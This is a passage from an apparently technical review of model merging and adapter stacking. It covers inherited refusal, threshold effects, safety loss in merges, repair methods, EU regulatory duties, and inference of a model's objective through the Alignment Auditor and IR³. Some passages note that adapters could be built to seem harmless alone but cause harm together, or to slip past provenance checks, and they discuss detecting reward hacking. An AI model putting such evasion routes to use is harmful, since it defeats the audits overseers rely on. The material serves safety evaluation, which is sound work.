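Merging left refusal almost unchanged, but classification accuracy fell below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four levels. The merged models therefore probably refused or replied in some other form instead of naming a level. The scores don't show whether the models still recognized harm and had only stopped reporting it.

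The two task vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't oppose each other. But in every layer, the refusal model's task vector was four to five times as long as the classifier's. TIES favours larger changes when it trims the task vectors and elects signs, and it resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in the refusal model's favour. Plain averaging halves both task vectors, which leaves the refusal model's changes four to five times as large.

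The refusal model had also trained on about 262,000 examples, against 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on 9,000 examples, which cut the number of large weight changes about fortyfold, and repeated the merges. Classification did not recover under linear averaging, SLERP or TIES, and its accuracy was at most 10.5%. With DARE and TIES combined, classification accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20.0%, but refusal fell from 85.3% to 29.2%.

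The researchers interpret this as causal evidence that size matters, with the caveat that the retrained refusal model was also worse at refusing, at 77.0% against 88.0% before. The rerun therefore changed the strength of the behaviour as well as the size of its task vector. Three of the four methods still lost classification, which also suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Rescaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging would be a cleaner test, which the researchers leave to future work.

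They also examined the models' 104 attention heads, which move information between tokens. The merges kept 49 to 65% of the heads that the classifier needed, yet classification still failed. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a behaviour has survived just because the relevant parts of the network are still in use.

The merged model inherits the two behaviours unevenly, since refusing was already the refusal model's main behaviour. Judging by its choices, it gives refusal far more weight than classification, even though the developer gave the components equal mixing weights. The merge would look successful on a jailbreak test, which would not detect the loss of graded judgement. The study covers only one small model, one pair of behaviours and equal weights, so different weights might preserve both behaviours.

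### Sudden changes with the mixing weight

Small changes in the mixing weight can also have large effects. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) merged two versions of Qwen3, one trained to answer directly and the other to reason at length first, at both 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The two versions were unusually far apart for a merge. The distance between them was 7.9% of the length of the direct model's weight vector at the smaller size and 3.8% at the larger, compared with about 0.6% for two earlier successful merges.

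The merges still worked, but reasoning did not increase steadily with the reasoning model's weight. As the weight rose from zero, accuracy on mathematics competitions and response length changed slowly, then climbed rapidly between about 0.6 and 0.7. The researchers examined that range in steps of 0.01, repeating each test 20 times. For the larger model, most of the gain on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025, it came between 0.61 and 0.65. Scores on HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three, began to rise significantly only at around 0.69.

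Part of this jump may come from the way competitions score answers. If a problem needs 50 correct steps in a row, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of solving it from 0.5% to 61%. At 99% per step, the chance of solving a 200-step problem is only 13%, which fits the fact that scores on harder competitions rose later. But scoring can't explain why the responses also became much longer over the same range.

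Lan and colleagues suggest that moving along the line between the two models resembles training one into the other, during which abilities can also appear suddenly. They present this as a hypothesis without a mathematical basis, and Qwen's developers did not train the reasoning model that way. *OckBench* (2025) also reports that stable reasoning began at a weight of about 0.6 in merged Qwen3 models. Both studies used the same model family, so the threshold may differ in others.

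Other behaviours shift more smoothly. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models on either multiple-choice or open-ended questions, then merged one of each in different proportions. On mathematics problems, the share of responses that reasoned from details to general conclusions fell steadily from nearly 85% to about 15% as the open-ended model's weight increased. The pattern was more complicated on a general knowledge test, where for several strategies the more common approach changed when the two models had nearly equal weights.

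*MI-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar gradual change between models that write long and short chains of reasoning. The researchers compared the chains by converting each one into a vector that represents its content. The closer two merges were in their mixing weights, the more similar their chains were.

These results are compatible because each study measured something different. A model's average style can change gradually while its performance on a task that needs many things to go right changes abruptly. The misalignment results show the same contrast. With a benign partner, broad misalignment in Qwen fell from 37% to 10% of its original level between mixing weights of 0.3 and 0.4, while the oracle's score rose almost evenly as the missing part returned. Evaluators should therefore retest a merge after even a small change to its mixing weight.

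The jump in reasoning is still inherited from one component, which already reasoned at length. The mixing weight only determined when the behaviour appeared.

### Results outside the components' range

Some merges do better than every component. Lan and colleagues found merges that were more accurate than the reasoning model and used fewer tokens, at weights of 0.8 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.7 for the larger. They suspect that the reasoning model's later training lengthened its answers without making them more accurate on these tests, and that merging partly undid this.

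Such gains are small when developers combine models without a clear plan. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, some with overlapping or conflicting aims. It merged random subsets and tested them on 16 benchmarks. Merging all 12 with task arithmetic beat the best single version by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points for three of the base models, and fell 0.6 points short for the fourth. Fewer than half of the individual versions beat their own base model, so the gains came from combining them rather than from including strong ones.

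Two newer methods, which reshape the task vectors before or after adding them, produced models that were less accurate than the base models, by an average of 2.4 and 5.4 points when all 12 versions were merged. Both methods also moved the weights much further from the base model than task arithmetic did, which may be why accuracy fell.

A change in accuracy isn't evidence of a new behaviour. The clearest new behaviours in these experiments are faults. Lan and colleagues found that some merged models mixed their two components' response styles and left stray reasoning tags in their answers. This lowered their creative writing scores, though human readers did not find the writing itself worse. In a more extreme case, Shi and colleagues tested a negative mixing weight and got a model that repeated one word over and over. These faults look like damage from merging and don't suggest a new goal,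 but accuracy tests would be unlikely to reveal one.

### Is a merge at least as safe as the base model?

Developers sometimes merge an instruction-tuned model back towards its base model, which has only been pretrained. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this to correct the overconfidence that instruction tuning had caused. On a difficult knowledge test, Gemma-3-12B's average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.02 before instruction tuning to 0.53 after it. A merge with a weight of 0.4 on the tuned model reduced the gap to 0.22 and was more accurate than either component.

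Hu and colleagues recognize that such merges could weaken safety training, but they argue that the base model sets a "Safety Floor". They claim that a merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model, and that any merge of the two must be at least as safe as the base model alone. Their results don't support the second claim. The table shows some of their scores on ToxiGen, which tests toxicity (higher is safer), and WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm (lower is safer).

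| Weight on the tuned model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

All nine Qwen merges scored as less safe than the base model on ToxiGen, and six of them also did on WMDP. All nine Gemma merges scored as less safe than both components on WMDP. The differences are only one to three points and could be noise, but they are enough to show that merges can't be assumed safe without testing.

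The first step away from the tuned model also had the largest effect. Giving the base model a weight of 0.1 removed about two-thirds of Gemma's gain on ToxiGen and all of Qwen's, far more than the tenth a developer might expect.

There is no general reason to expect a merged model to behave at least as well as its worse component. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) comes closest to giving one. It argues that if an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model from the same base lie in a connected low-loss region, their merge has a loss no higher than the worse component's plus a small term. Even if this is true, it limits only average prediction error, and a model can predict text well and still comply with a dangerous request.

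A merge may also be more useful than the base model to someone with bad intentions. At equal weights, the Gemma merge scored almost the same as the base model on ToxiGen, but it followed instructions correctly 47.5% of the time on a standard test, compared with 19.4% for the base model. The claim about new risk is easier to defend, since anyone with both models can make the merge themselves. But that claim is about the risk added by publishing the merge, and it doesn't show that a company can safely replace a tuned model with a merge in its own product.

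Earlier work had found merges that were less safe than any of their components. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, merged three models that gave safe responses to 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% of unsafe prompts. They chose the mixing weights by evolutionary search, judging them only on examples of expert answers. The merges gave safe responses to 49.1% of the prompts with TIES and 48.3% with DARE and TIES combined.

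When the researchers added examples of refusals to the search, these figures rose to 76.6% and 81.1%, and accuracy on most tests also improved. The components were the same in both searches, so the loss of safety came largely from leaving safety out of the selection criterion. The results are less bleak than the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", suggests. In another test, they merged a model that was safe on 97.9% of prompts with one that was safe on 48.3%. With refusals included in the search, the merged model was safe on about 96%.

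### Merging as a repair

Merging can also restore safety that a model has lost. Even fine-tuning on harmless data, such as school mathematics, can make a model more likely to answer dangerous questions. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) repairs this by merging the fine-tuned adapter with a second adapter trained on harmful prompts and safe replies. It merges only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have moved the model away from safe behaviour.

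To find those layers, they subtract the base model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's, which gives a matrix V for each layer. V represents the changes that made the model safer, along with everything else it learned in instruction tuning. They then compare the layer's fine-tuning update, ΔW, with the part of it that lies along V:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

A low ρ means the update points mostly away from the directions in V. If ρ is below a threshold, typically 0.6 to 0.8, the method replaces the layer's update with a weighted average of the fine-tuned and safety-trained updates. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged.

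The researchers tested the method on four models fine-tuned on school mathematics. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, and accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| | Unsafe, original (%) | Unsafe, fine-tuned (%) | Unsafe, repaired (%) | Mathematics, fine-tuned (%) | Mathematics, repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
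| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Three of the four repaired models gave fewer unsafe responses than they had before fine-tuning, with almost no loss of mathematical skill. The pattern was the same after fine-tuning on medical questions. Both times, only Llama-2 had been safer before fine-tuning than after the repair. The direction of each update mattered more than its size. When the researchers chose layers by how far the weights had moved, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1%, and its unsafe responses fell only to 17.4%.

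The repair also works through inheritance, because the refusals come from the safety-trained adapter. This fits Choudhary and colleagues' finding that refusal transfers easily, and it raises the same concern about what else the model may have lost. DirectHarm contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether a repaired model has started to refuse harmless ones, as their refusal model did.

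Song and Zheng describe a more aggressive repair that moves a model's weights past the aligned version, further in the direction that alignment training moved them. This may strengthen the training's effects, but it can break the model. When Hu and colleagues increased the weight on instruction tuning from 1.1 to 2, the share of instructions the model followed correctly fell from 75.4% to 10.3%, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%.

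## Can adapters that were checked one by one be trusted when combined?

Adapters can pass every check alone and still fail when combined. Separate test results are useful, but finding out what a composed model is optimizing requires testing that model. Developers who stack adapters often have results for each one but none for the combination, and there are usually far too many possible combinations to test them all.

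### Why separate checks don't add up

Stacking two adapters adds their weight updates exactly, but the resulting change in the network's output is not the sum of the changes each adapter causes alone. Many units inside a network output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose one such unit has a threshold of 1, and its input on a certain prompt is 0 in the reference model. Adapters P and Q each raise that input by 0.6, and adapter R lowers it by 0.5.

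| Adapters applied | Input to the unit | Does it switch on? |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 0.6 | No |
| Q alone | 0.6 | No |
| P and Q at full strength | 1.2 | Yes |
| P and Q at half strength | 0.6 | No |
| P, Q and R at full strength | 0.7 | No |

If this unit makes later layers abandon a refusal, tests of P and Q alone on that prompt will show nothing wrong.

Adapters also interact without thresholds, because changes to successive layers multiply. If P changes two successive layers by P₁ and P₂, and Q changes them by Q₁ and Q₂, applying both adapters adds the terms P₂Q₁ + Q₂P₁ to the sum of their separate effects. These terms are zero if either adapter is missing, so testing one adapter alone can't measure them.

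Even if the effects of two adapters add together, the combination may fail a test that each adapter passed alone. Suppose a developer accepts any adapter that keeps harmful answers below 1%. The reference model gives them 0.1% of the time, and each of two adapters raises the log-odds by 2, which brings the rate to 0.7%, so both pass. Together they raise the log-odds by 4, and the rate becomes 5.2%. The developer could have predicted this if the test records included each adapter's score instead of only "pass".

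*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) tested public adapters alone and together. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a mathematics adapter raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 2.9 points, and a general language adapter lowered it by 13.3. Adding these changes predicts a loss of 10.4 points, but the merge lost only 5.1. The gap is about twice its standard error if we treat the scores as independent, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the separate effects of four adapters add up to a loss of 10.6 points, close to the merge's actual loss of 10.5 (9.2 in a later run). Nothing in the separate scores showed in advance whether adding them would predict the merged result.

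The Llama merge also lost 18.3 points on a programming test. The code adapter was the only one the researchers had run on that test by itself, and it lost 3.0 points. The rest of the loss could have come from the other three adapters or from interactions among the four. This uncertainty is common when developers test each adapter mainly on its own subject.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, found that merging adapters made answers worse even when every adapter was relevant. They trained one adapter on each of 15 research papers, then merged exactly the adapters each question required. Answers were best with one adapter and got steadily worse as the number rose to five. In a related test that merged three adapters per question, performance collapsed when the adapters were added at full strength. Dividing each adapter's update by the number of adapters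 recovered most of the loss.

### Adapters trained on top of other adapters

These examples all involve adapters trained separately and then summed. A developer can instead train Q with P already active, so that training accounts for their combined effect. If switching on the unit in the example lowers the reward, training can steer Q away from raising the unit's input by another 0.6. A test at the end of the run also covers both adapters together.

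That test is valid only for the stack it was run on. If someone removes P, changes its mixing weight or installs a newer version, Q will run in conditions nobody has tested. Q may have learned to compensate for something P does, and without P that compensation could become a fault. Q's reference model is the original model plus P, so comparing the finished stack with the original model gives an implicit reward that reflects both training runs.

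### Too many combinations to test

Twenty adapters can form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 non-empty sets of any size. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which proposes a way to document fine-tuned models, estimates that a full audit takes minutes to hours of compute for training recipes like its own. At one hour per combination, a single machine would take 8 days to audit the pairs, about seven weeks for the triples and 120 years for all the sets. These figures assume that each adapter is either off or at full strength. If each could be off or at any of three strengths, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations.

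Some systems also choose their adapters while running. Back and colleagues tested a system that picks the three most relevant adapters for each question and merges them. With 15 adapters there are 455 possible triples, and users' questions determine which ones the system merges.

Testing only pairs, or only the full set, can miss unsafe combinations. If three adapters each raise the unit's input by 0.4, any two are safe together (0.8 in total), but all three are not (1.2). In the table above, P, Q and R pass together, but P and Q fail without R.

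A developer therefore has to choose which combinations to test. The obvious priorities are those already in use, at their actual mixing weights, and those that documentation or example code recommends. For a system that picks adapters as it runs, the developer can use logs to find the most common combinations. The developer can also add up the adapters' separate log-odds shifts and start with combinations whose predicted total is close to the limit, although this won't reveal interactions between adapters. The safest policy is to block untested combinations.

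Testing after each addition is also practical, because a stack of 20 adapters built in one fixed order needs only 20 tests. When Aharon and colleagues did this with four adapters at full strength, mathematics accuracy fell from 70.7% to 68.5%, 65.1%, 62.9% and 61.5%. At half strength, it never fell below 68.3%.

### Checking where an adapter came from

A developer can at least check that each adapter fits the model and does something. Aharon and colleagues propose two checks:

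1. Base version. The adapter's configuration file must name exactly the model to which the developer will apply it.
2. Update size. The norm of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes) must be greater than 1.0.

Two of their six candidates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed. One, a supposed code adapter, had a norm of 0.02 and effectively did nothing. The other was listed online as an adapter for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Its norm was 46, compared with 1.1 to 16.6 for the four that passed. The researchers then merged different sets of adapters at full strength and measured accuracy on the school mathematics problems.

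| Adapters merged | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
| The four that passed | 61.5 |
| The four that passed and the no-op | 61.2 |
| The four that passed and the wrong-version adapter | 38.1 |
| Original selection: two that passed and both that failed | 49.1 |

The original selection lost 21.7 points, while the four adapters that passed lost 9.2. The failed adapters therefore inflated the apparent damage from merging by about 12 points, which the paper's abstract rounds to 10. Nearly all of the inflation came from the wrong-version adapter. Researchers who skip such checks may be blaming merging methods for damage caused by a mismatched component.

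A quick behavioural test would probably have missed the mismatch, because on ten short prompts the wrong-version adapter changed the model's next-token probabilities by an amount within the good adapters' range. The size check can also miss this problem. Two of four candidates for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 failed because they named versions 0.1 and 0.2, but their norms were 3.6 and 7.2, well above the minimum.

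In a random sample of 80 adapters from search results for the two models, only six passed, so a developer who relies on search could easily pick the wrong one. Many of the other 74 may still work well on the version they name. The version check depends on the configuration file being correct.

Neither check gives any information about what an adapter has learned to prefer. Reversing the sign of every weight change leaves the named version and the norm unchanged, but for a small update it approximately reverses the adapter's effect on the logits, and with it the implicit reward. An adapter that makes a model more honest could therefore get the same results as one that makes it less honest. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter can pass and still be weak or harmful. Someone could also deliberately supply adapters that seem harmless alone but cause harm together.

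An adapter's label isn't a reliable guide to its effect either. The Llama mathematics adapter, used alone, lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 4.7 points. The best combination found in a search over mixing weights for the four adapters gave this one a weight of −0.5. On the full test, that combination scored 67.2%, which was better than combining all four at full strength but worse than combining them all at half strength (70.5%).

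The version check is still worth doing before trying to infer an objective, because the weighted-sum results require the adapters to share a reference model, and an adapter trained on another version doesn't share it.

### Who has to test again after a merge?

In the European Union, the answer depends on who merges the model and how people will use it. The EU AI Act places most duties on a model's provider, normally the organization that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) explains how the Commission applies this rule to modified models. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks and include most large language models.

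The guidelines mention merging by name. If a provider merges versions of its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage, so the provider must keep its documentation up to date. If the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing the model's risks.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

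Merging alone takes far less computation than that figure. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token, and a third of that is 1.6 × 10²³. Averaging two such models takes about three operations per weight, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ in total, so the figure is nearly seven trillion times larger.

The total is higher if the components' training also counts. Under an annex to the guidelines, a provider includes that training when calculating whether a merged model has reached the systemic-risk threshold. Whether the same rule applies to the one-third criterion is open to interpretation, but the answer would rarely matter for adapters. Training 20 of them on 100 million tokens each would take about 0.02% of the original compute in the example above.

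A merge could still qualify without meeting the compute criterion, because compute is not the only thing that can show a significant change, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). A merge that stripped the safety training from a very capable model might therefore make the company that made it the merged model's provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and links them specifically to the one-third figure. It also says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

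Compute is a poor measure of how much a merge changes a model. The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change the model significantly, but it assumes that modifications typically involve further training. Merging involves none, yet it can change behaviour a great deal. Hu and colleagues found that a small weight on the base model undid most of a tuned model's gain on a toxicity test.

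*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes measuring the change in behaviour directly by comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. It suggests compute as a substitute that is easier to measure. Measuring behaviour would suit merges much better, but the study doesn't set a threshold for how much change makes a new model.

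Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that a modified model complies when the modification falls below the Commission's threshold. The firm infers that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original provider about the change. Orrick recommends contracts that require modifiers to report changes, but such contracts are hard to use with open models that anyone can download and merge. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, advises companies below the threshold to record why they fall below it.

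Even a company that does become a provider may not have to re-test much. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the company's duties cover only the modification and are mainly to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The explicit duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks applies only to models with systemic risk.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, don't depend on compute. A change not foreseen in the original assessment counts as a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes that change becomes the provider, and the system needs a new assessment. A merge could easily qualify. Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay these rules until late 2027 or 2028.

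Even these rules may not cover a combination of separately approved parts. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European policy research centre, describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and two others use its score to advise on anaesthetic and to set alarms for patients who are getting worse. The vendor of the first system improves its accuracy in a planned update, which needs no new assessment. The update slightly changes what the scores mean, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. CERRE leaves open how the law should treat such a change and which of the companies should be responsible for it.

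## Can the objective be inferred from the model's choices?

An evaluator can infer part of a model's objective from its choices. In published experiments, an inferred reward picked out the trained model's response from a pair about three times in four, and some inferred rewards were accurate enough to train a new model with. But those experiments used ordinary fine-tuned models whose training reward the researchers already knew, whereas nobody knows the true objective of a merged model. An evaluator can still measure how well the sum of its components' preferences explains a merged model's choices.

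The general technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to produce behaviour. For a language model, researchers usually give the same prompts to the fine-tuned model and its reference model, then look for a reward that ranks the fine-tuned model's responses higher. This comparison excludes traits the models share, such as correct grammar, which fine-tuning didn't create.

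### The first reconstructions

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used reinforcement learning to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic, then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. Their inferred reward was a single linear layer on top of a frozen model's internal representation of the text. If x is the reward of a non-toxic response minus that of a toxic one, the training loss was −x when x was positive and −2x when it was negative. A wrongly ranked pair therefore raised the loss twice as much as a correctly ranked pair with the same margin lowered it.

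On 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, the two inferred rewards classified 84.2% and 88.5% correctly. The researchers also trained fresh models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the original training had cut the rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the inferred reward cut it to 6.2%. The larger model gives weaker evidence because its original training had barely changed the rate, from 23.7% to 22.2%. Training on the inferred reward brought it to 22.3%.

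The method also used data already sorted by the property it was meant to infer. Joselowitz and colleagues paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the untrained one. Someone auditing a merged model doesn't know in advance which property to sort by.

The inferred reward wasn't unique either. Sixty passes over the data produced 60 rewards. Among eight that classified well, some mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But an evaluator still can't tell from these rewards what the model is optimizing.

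### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, dealt with this ambiguity by estimating how plausible each possible reward is. Their Alignment Auditor works as follows:

1. Collect pairs. The fine-tuned model and the baseline model each continue the same prompt for about 20 tokens.
2. Compute features. Averaging a model's internal vectors over the tokens of a response y gives a list of numbers, φ(y). The method for computing them stays fixed.
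3. Assume a linear reward, R(y) = θ · φ(y), with one weight in θ for each feature.
4. Link the reward to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons. The probability that the fine-tuned model's response y⁺ beats the baseline's response y⁻ is 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)])), where α is a constant. With α = 1, a lead of 1 in reward gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.
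5. Update the weights. Each weight starts with a bell curve centred on zero. Bayes' theorem then shifts belief towards weights that make the observed pairs probable. The exact result (the posterior) is too hard to calculate, so the method approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight.
6. Repeat. The researchers split the pairs into five rounds, and the posterior from each round becomes the starting point for the next. They track the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. It falls as the range of plausible rewards contracts.

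The method was tested on seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, all trained against a toxicity classifier. Two Llama models trained for helpfulness were also audited. In the table, the score for single responses is the chance that the inferred reward ranks a randomly chosen good response above a randomly chosen bad one.

| | Toxicity, Llama 1B | Toxicity, Llama 8B | Helpfulness, Llama 1B | Helpfulness, Llama 8B |
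|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly (%) | 75.2 | 77.3 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| Score for single responses | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant after five rounds | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

An accuracy of 75% is hard to judge without knowing the maximum possible accuracy, which can be below 100% because two models often write similar things. In the earlier example with three possible responses, even the exact implicit reward would rank the merged model's response higher only 66% of the time, counting ties as half. An evaluator who has both models' weights can calculate this maximum from the probabilities the models assign to responses, and report it alongside the inferred reward's accuracy.

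### Does contraction mean the answer is settled?

Bou and colleagues treat contraction, a narrowing of the range of possible rewards, as evidence that the method is ruling out rival rewards. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, five rounds narrowed the range more than a single round did, with a log-determinant of −897 compared with −196. But this did not consistently improve predictions of which model wrote a response. The five-round reward ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the single-round reward's 76.0%, while its score for single responses was higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.80.

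The log-determinant also sums over all the weights, which makes the change look larger than it is. If the number of weights equals the width of this model's internal vectors, 2,048, a fall of 701 means a typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16%.

Using a separate bell curve for each weight causes a more serious problem. If two features always rise and fall together, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not how that sum is divided between them. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data add 100 to every entry of the inverse covariance matrix, which greatly reduces the uncertainty about the sum. The exact posterior then has a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight, but the approximation gives 0.10 because it calculates each weight's spread as if the other weight were known. More data of the same kind would make the approximation narrower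 still. An evaluator should therefore check whether features are correlated before taking contraction as evidence that the data have determined a weight.

Bou and colleagues also tested whether the method can detect its own mistakes. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured how well different signals identified the affected responses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.70, and the variance of a response's reward across the posterior 0.86 to 0.88. This variance also correlated at 0.989 with the response's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation is expected, because in a linear model with a separate bell curve for each weight, the variance grows with the squares of the features. The variance is good at detecting unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show whether the reward relies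 on a shortcut.

The last test was to train the baseline model on the inferred reward. With the first-round reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from the later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true classifier did. The first-round reward's failure had not shown up in ranking pairs, where a single-round reward did as well as the five-round one. Those pairs contained only text that the two original models would write, while training on a reward pushes a model towards text that neither would write.

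An evaluator could run the same steps on a merged model by pairing its responses with the reference model's. But Bou and colleagues audited models that each had one known reward, and they chose prompts that brought out the relevant behaviour. An evaluator of a merged model would need prompts covering every component's subject, and would have no true reward to compare with the result.

### Learning the features as well

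*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed features with a neural network that learns its own. The network is trained to pick out the fine-tuned model's response from several baseline responses to the same prompt. It scores every response, exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities.

Suppose fine-tuning made the first of two candidates four times as probable and left the second's probability unchanged. The odds that the fine-tuned model wrote the first are then 4 to 1, so the best scores differ by log 4, or about 1.39. This is also the difference in implicit reward when β is 1. The network can therefore learn the implicit reward from sample text alone, which would be useful for a composed system that an evaluator can query but can't inspect.

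To make the result readable, Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The total reward is then the sum of the features' contributions. To find features linked to reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer wanted), they flagged those whose contribution on known examples of hacking was more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

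The inferred rewards correlated with the true training rewards at 0.89 or higher. New models trained on the inferred rewards won 48 to 52% of comparisons with the original models. The flagged features identified hacked outputs with more than 90% precision.

These results are stronger than the Alignment Auditor's, but they also come from models with known training rewards, and the last step needs examples of the fault in question. For a merge, the method would have to recover the implicit reward accurately, and the same few features would have to account for most of that reward in every subject.

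### Explaining a merge through its components

Evaluators can often obtain a merged model's components, which allows a more direct method. We derived the following method from the result for whole-response output mixing, and no published audit of a merged model appears to have used it.

Take two responses, a and b, to the same prompt x. For any model π, define:

d = log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))

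This is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards with β = 1, and any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. Write d₁ and d₂ for the components and d_M for the merged model. If the merge behaved exactly like whole-response output mixing, d_M would equal w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ for every pair. In general, the evaluator can fit:

d_M = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + e

Least squares fitting finds the coefficients a₁ and a₂ that minimize the sum of e² over many pairs. The formula needs no constant term, because swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of every term. The coefficients estimate how much each component really counts, and the residual e measures what no weighted sum of the components can explain.

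| | d₁ | d₂ | d_M | 0.3d₁ + 0.7d₂ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Pair 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Pair 3, if the merge behaved differently | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 fit the first three rows perfectly. If the merge's value for the third pair were 2.5, those weights would leave a residual of 1.5, so the merge would favour response a much more than its components' preferences imply.

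Fitting all three pairs again after that change would partly hide the problem. Least squares would move the weights to 0.55 and 0.95 and spread the error over the pairs, with residuals of −0.5, −0.5 and 1.0. The evaluator should therefore fit the weights on some pairs and calculate the residuals on others. The evaluator should also read the pairs with the largest residuals, since an average over thousands of ordinary pairs can hide a rare behaviour.

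If the evaluator already has suitable responses, the models don't need to generate new ones. The evaluator runs each response once through the reference model, the merge and every component, and the remaining steps are arithmetic.

### Reading the coefficients

If the coefficients add up to less than 1, the merge stays closer to the reference model than a full-strength mix would. The merging method may have shrunk the components' changes or damaged what they learned. A negative coefficient means the merge works against that component's preferences.

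A component's influence depends on both its coefficient and the typical size of its differences. If both coefficients are 0.5 but the second component's differences are typically five times as large, the second component will usually determine the choice when the two disagree. This could happen in merges like the one Choudhary and colleagues made, where one task vector was much longer than the other. The evaluator should report each coefficient multiplied by the typical size of its component's differences, as well as the coefficient itself.

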